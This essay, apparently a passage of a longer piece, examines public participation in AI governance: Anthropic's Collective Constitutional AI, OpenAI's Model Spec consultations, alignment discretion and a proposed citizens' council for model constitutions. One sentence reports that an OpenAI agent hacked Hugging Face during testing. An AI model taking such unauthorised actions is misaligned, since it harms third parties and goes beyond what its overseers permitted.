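Winterthur shows that a civic process can work well without a public mandate. The foundation that pays for it could end it, but the members control the money while it runs. In 2024 they chose how much of the budget to allocate by the Method of Equal Shares and how much by discussion. A company could give a panel similar control over part of a model's training.

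A government's backing doesn't guarantee that proposals will be adopted either. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate brought together 150 people drawn by lot in 2019 and 2020. President Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", then rejected three and weakened others. When the members graded the government's response in 2021, their average score was 3.3 out of 10. French voters could at least consider this at the next presidential election, while a chatbot's users can't vote for its developer's board.

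### Anthropic and Collective Constitutional AI

AI companies have occasionally asked the public for more than comparisons. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults what principles an AI model should follow. They recruited a sample meant to resemble the population in age, gender, income and geography. Participants used Polis, as in vTaiwan, to submit 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The average participant therefore voted on only a few dozen statements.

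The organisers wrote some example statements to start the discussion and decided which submissions to remove as irrelevant or repetitive. But participants could add their own statements, so they had more influence over the agenda than raters who only see the model's answers.

Polis divided the participants into two groups with different voting patterns. To find statements that both groups supported, the organisers used a measure called group-aware consensus, which multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose one group contains 70% of the participants and the other 30%:

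| | Large group | Small group | All participants | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 95% | 40% | 79% | 0.38 |
| Statement 2 | 75% | 70% | 74% | 0.53 |

Statement 1 has more supporters overall, but Statement 2 ranks higher because each group counts equally. This rule protects the small group from principles it dislikes, but it also removes principles that matter a lot to one side. In practice, the participants didn't reach a consensus on whether AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, or on whether it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, so neither statement became a principle.

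The organisers merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for comparing answers. About half the ideas in the resulting public constitution also appeared in the one Anthropic had written. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. Saffron Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that the two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and that people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics. This is good evidence that a company can train a usable model on principles from the public, but it doesn't show that participants would have approved of the model's answers.

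This research had little effect on Anthropic's products. The company wrote in the Claude 3 model card, published in March 2024, that it had added one principle from the research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. It had not committed to adopting the whole document. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, observes in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026) that no formal democratic oversight shaped Claude's constitution.

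In June 2023, CIP ran a separate process with OpenAI in which 1,000 Americans ranked and submitted statements about the risks of AI. OpenAI agreed to take part in a discussion and, as CIP put it, to "consider and respond to" the findings. Governments make roughly the same kind of promise to advisory citizens' assemblies.

### OpenAI and the Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Pilot studies with around 1,000 people informed some changes to the version published in February 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, gives a more detailed account of a consultation.

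About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part in the August study. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree and prepared four answers to each, three of them designed to cover a range of opinions. Participants did not propose topics or read the Model Spec. Each person ranked the answers to 5 to 20 prompts, explained their choices, and wrote and scored criteria for a good answer. Ranking four answers produces six pairwise comparisons, so each person supplied 30 to 120 comparisons.

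To test whether the public agreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model use that document to rank the same answers people had ranked. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, people disagreed with its ranking of about one pair in five, whereas a random ranking would match theirs on half. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience.

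The 80% measures agreement with one model's reading of the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the document leaves a lot open to interpretation, that another model might read it differently, and that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced it. A ranker that has already learned what people tend to like could make the same choices as them even if the written rules did not support those choices.

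OpenAI looked for possible changes in two ways. A researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a reasoning model looked for patterns of disagreement, proposed changes and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as how participants would want a model to handle indirect signs of suicidal intent, but could not have read responses from a much larger group.

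OpenAI then decided internally what to adopt. It was less willing to change rules that users and developers can't override, so the public had the least influence over them. The company also didn't check the final proposals with the participants.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's second-hand summary, lists some of the results. OpenAI clarified that political content for a broad audience is allowed whatever the topic or politician, provided it doesn't manipulate particular groups. It rejected more tailored political content, which many participants wanted, because of the risk of mass targeting. It also postponed allowing erotica for consenting adults, which a large share of participants supported.

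There are sensible reasons for caution about personalised political persuasion. But the participants judged single answers and were not asked to consider what might happen if millions of people received such content. The study's design therefore made its results easy to overrule. A citizens' assembly would have heard evidence about mass targeting before it voted, and a company that rejected its recommendation would have had to explain why the assembly had got the balance wrong.

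In October 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica after all. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the decision by writing that the company is "not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025). The survey may have encouraged the decision, although OwnYourAI describes the idea as in line with what OpenAI already intended. In either case, OpenAI itself made both the earlier decision to wait and the later one to go ahead.

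OpenAI has kept this authority since. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose changes, that dozens have contributed text, and that a group from across the company approves the final version. Outsiders can send feedback. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values (faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care). It again invited comments. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users guide the model within both.

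### Who interprets the principles

Voting on written principles avoids the need to vote on an endless list of possible answers. A panel can read a few dozen principles, discuss them and vote on them with any of the voting rules that cities use. But somebody still has to apply the principles to answers the panel never saw.

OpenAI's Model Spec states that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. Two people could vote for this rule and still disagree about which requests it covers. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to write the plan, and counts it as a violation if the model first insists on discussing the ethics. Someone who voted for both "care" and "human agency" might want either response.

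OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a constitution that needs case law, meaning past rulings that settle how general rules apply. Courts are usually separate from the people who wrote the constitution, and the losing side can often appeal. OpenAI, by contrast, writes the Model Spec, trains the model on it and judges whether the model complies.

In 2025, Maarten Buyl and colleagues proposed ways to measure this freedom of interpretation, which they call alignment discretion. For any two answers to a prompt, each principle either favours one or is neutral. If all the non-neutral principles favour the same answer, there is a consensus. If principles favour different answers, or all are neutral, the rater or model has to use discretion.

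Adopting more principles can give the company more discretion, because it has to decide what to do when they conflict. Suppose each principle independently has a 40% chance of favouring one answer, a 10% chance of favouring the other and a 50% chance of being neutral. Two principles would conflict in 8% of comparisons, while at least two of ten would conflict in 65%. Real principles overlap, so the increase would probably be smaller. Even so, a panel that adopts every popular principle may leave more decisions to the company than one that adopts a few and ranks them.

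Buyl and colleagues measured how often raters went against a consensus of the principles in sets of human comparisons about safety, and which principles took priority when they conflicted. Raters sometimes chose the answer that the principles opposed. Models trained on the data also prioritised the principles differently from the raters. The researchers used a language model to decide which answer each principle favoured, so their results also depend on that model's interpretation. Still, the results show that people can learn little from a published list of principles about what happens when two of them conflict.

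A model can also fail to follow clear principles. OpenAI concedes that its models don't fully reflect the Model Spec, partly because training lags behind the document and can't cover every situation, and partly because models sometimes learn the right behaviour for the wrong reasons. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* connects the October 2026 rewrite with the scrutiny OpenAI faced after one of its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing. A public vote on principles would not have prevented the hack by itself.

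City officials also have discretion, since a vote for a playground doesn't specify the height of the slide. But residents can visit the playground and complain. They also voted for a particular project at a stated cost, which leaves less to interpret than a vote for honesty or care.

### Whether AI companies need a public mandate

Some philosophers doubt that more public participation in AI is a good idea. In "Against 'Democratizing AI'" (2022), Johannes Himmelreich argues that such participation doesn't meet a real demand for legitimacy. A company that builds a chatbot, for example, doesn't govern its users the way a state governs its residents. He adds that participation duplicates the work of existing institutions, such as legislatures and regulators. Participation also takes time and money, which people don't have in equal amounts, and the participants may overlook serious moral problems.

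Himmelreich's last objection is that participation is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. Someone denied a loan because of a biased algorithm needs a way to overturn the decision, which a seat on a panel doesn't provide. He would rather make the agencies that write and enforce rules more democratic.

His point about existing institutions is strongest for harms the law already covers, such as discrimination in lending, and weaker for a model's default answers on contested subjects. Legislatures rarely regulate those answers, and many people wouldn't want them to, but a few companies set these defaults for hundreds of millions of users. Users can switch to another model, which makes a company's power different from a state's. But switching doesn't help people affected by how others use a model, and the alternatives may behave similarly.

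Asking everybody about everything would favour people with spare time, as Himmelreich fears, but an organiser can instead pay a small panel to study one question. In *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026), Kris Rose, who worked on public consultations at Meta, suggests that the public should choose the values and priorities and experts should work out how to implement them. This would save participants a lot of technical work. Buyl and colleagues' findings complicate this division, because experts who decide what happens when honesty conflicts with kindness are also choosing values.

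Rose also expects consultation to increase trust. He cites Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, who found that trust in the government grew from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 after reforms that included new digital tools. But Taiwan also elected a new government in 2016 and had an unusually successful response to the pandemic in 2020, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the increase came from consultation.

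Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, two philosophers who have worked at Google, offer a different reason to involve other people. In a 2025 article, they describe alignment, which means that a model has the right goals and values, as the fair treatment of people's claims. In their view, a model should follow principles that come out of a fair process, so that people with different values have a reason to accept them. Gabriel and Keeling argue that it isn't enough for a model to do what its user intends or to be helpful, honest and harmless. These standards don't settle what a model should do when people's interests conflict, and developers can't justify them to everyone a model affects.

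A landlord might ask a model to help write a letter pressuring a tenant to leave. Following the landlord's intention ignores the tenant, and the instruction to "be helpful and harmless" doesn't specify how much pressure is too much. Gabriel and Keeling argue that the answer should come from principles that both landlord and tenant could regard as fairly chosen, even if one of them dislikes the result.

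This explains better than users' satisfaction does why company control might be a problem, but it doesn't settle which process a company should use. Several voting rules are arguably fair and can still give different results, so people could agree that a fair process is needed and still disagree about the principles. It also doesn't fully answer Himmelreich, because an elected legislature might be the fairest process available.

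Aviv Ovadya and colleagues treat democratic control of an organisation as a matter of degree. Their Democracy Levels framework, which they presented in 2024 and developed further in 2025, has six levels, from 0 to 5, based on how much decision-making power the organisation has handed over to a democratic process. At level 0, the organisation decides alone. Above that, a democratic process can inform its decisions, and at higher levels the process makes binding decisions and no longer depends on the organisation to start it. The framework also covers the quality of the process, such as whether participants are representative and well informed.

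By this measure, both company consultations were near the bottom, because Anthropic and OpenAI were free to ignore the results. The Winterthur committee has more power, but over a much smaller question. The levels don't account for the size of the question, so a company could rank high by handing over full control of its chatbot's greeting while keeping every important decision. Ovadya and colleagues argue that democratic control is most valuable for decisions with large effects on society, so anyone using the levels should first ask what a panel is deciding.

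### Who counts as the public

It is fairly clear who may vote in a city. Warsaw lets its residents decide, even though its parks also matter to commuters. An AI model has no residents, so it is less clear whose feedback should count. Jessica Dai, who co-created the table comparing social choice with RLHF, raises this problem in *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026), a report on a workshop about public feedback for AI. She supports such feedback and thinks it could influence important decisions, but she doubts that any of the usual ways of collecting it reaches "the public".

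One option is to listen to users. Dai has studied posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where some users describe what they care about in their own words. But people who post there aren't typical users, and users aren't the only people AI affects. Records of conversations also don't show why someone used a model or what happened afterwards.

Researchers can also recruit people for a study, as OpenAI did. This lets them ask precise questions, but typical academic studies pay up to $10 an hour, which Dai notes is below the minimum wage in 30 US states. It is hard to tell how this pay affects who takes part.

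Opinion polls have similar problems, though Dai thinks they can show the general mood. One speaker at the workshop presented polls in which AI experts and Claude users were mostly positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was mostly negative. A company that consulted only its users could therefore misjudge the country's overall mood. Dai also considers letting anyone report a problem, which means organisers don't have to choose participants in advance.

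The right group to ask may depend on the question. Users seem a reasonable choice for questions about the length of answers, but tenants should have a say in how a model helps landlords. A group that is asked only once also has little chance to change the company's questions. *Experimental Publics*, a paper on events where members of the public try to make AI systems fail, distinguishes between instrumental feedback, which helps improve a system, and deliberative feedback. It relates this distinction to a 1920s debate between Walter Lippmann, who thought ordinary people could play only a limited role in government, and John Dewey, who had more faith in public discussion. The feedback in OpenAI's study was mainly instrumental, since participants supplied judgments and the company chose the questions.

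### A citizens' council for model constitutions

Frazier's proposal, published in June 2026, would give companies a financial reason to follow citizens' choices. A "People's AI Constitution Council" of 100 randomly selected Americans would choose three constitutions for AI models. Some federal contracts would be open only to companies that train their model on one of the three.

Council members would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on AI. They would choose among constitutions written by leading AI companies, a few research organisations, and members of the public who collected at least 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would help prepare the briefing, analyse the submissions and evaluate how models trained on each constitution behave. If AI capabilities changed a lot, CAISI could reconvene the Council and suggest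 amendments. Later Councils could keep, amend or replace earlier choices.

Companies could refuse and give up the contracts. Frazier expects few to do so, and thinks businesses and other customers would start to prefer approved models too. The main advantage over the consultations at Anthropic and OpenAI is that a company would lose contracts by rejecting a result it disliked.

The companies would still have a lot of influence over the options. They could submit their own constitutions, and if the Council chose three of those, some companies might not have to change anything. Each company could also pick whichever of the three suited it best, so the Council's power would mainly be to rule documents out. Outsiders could submit a constitution by collecting enough signatures, but that is much easier for a large campaign group than for a few dozen concerned tenants.

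Offering three constitutions protects a minority on the Council only if the voting rule lets the minority choose one of them. Suppose 60 members like constitutions A, B and C, and the other 40 like D, E and F. If each member votes for three and the top three win, the 60 choose all three. The Method of Equal Shares gives each member control of an equal part of the three places, so the 40 could choose one.

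A council of 100 would also be small enough for chance to affect its decisions. If 55% of Americans preferred one constitution to another, a purely random council would fail to produce a majority for it about 18% of the time. Quotas could reduce this risk, but people could still decline a two-year position. Yang and Bachmann report that only 37 of the 300 people invited to Winterthur's 2024 round agreed to take part, although the work lasted months rather than years.

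Someone would also have to decide whether a model follows its constitution. A company could adopt the approved text and interpret it as it liked, so the contract rule needs tests, and whoever writes them decides what the principles mean in practice. Frazier gives CAISI the job of evaluating models, which would move some of that discretion from the companies to the government. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose head the president can fire. A president who disliked the Council's choices could try to influence the briefing or the tests without removing any Council members.

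The US government has already used contracts to influence how models behave. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A randomly selected council with public rules would spread this power more widely, but voters could not remove its members at an election as they can a president.

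The Council would represent only Americans, while the largest AI companies have users all over the world. Frazier expects the approved constitutions to influence models well beyond government contracts. If he is right, people in Kenya or Chile, two of the countries in OpenAI's survey, could end up using models whose principles 100 Americans chose. These users have no vote now, because a few companies choose the principles, and the Council wouldn't give them one.
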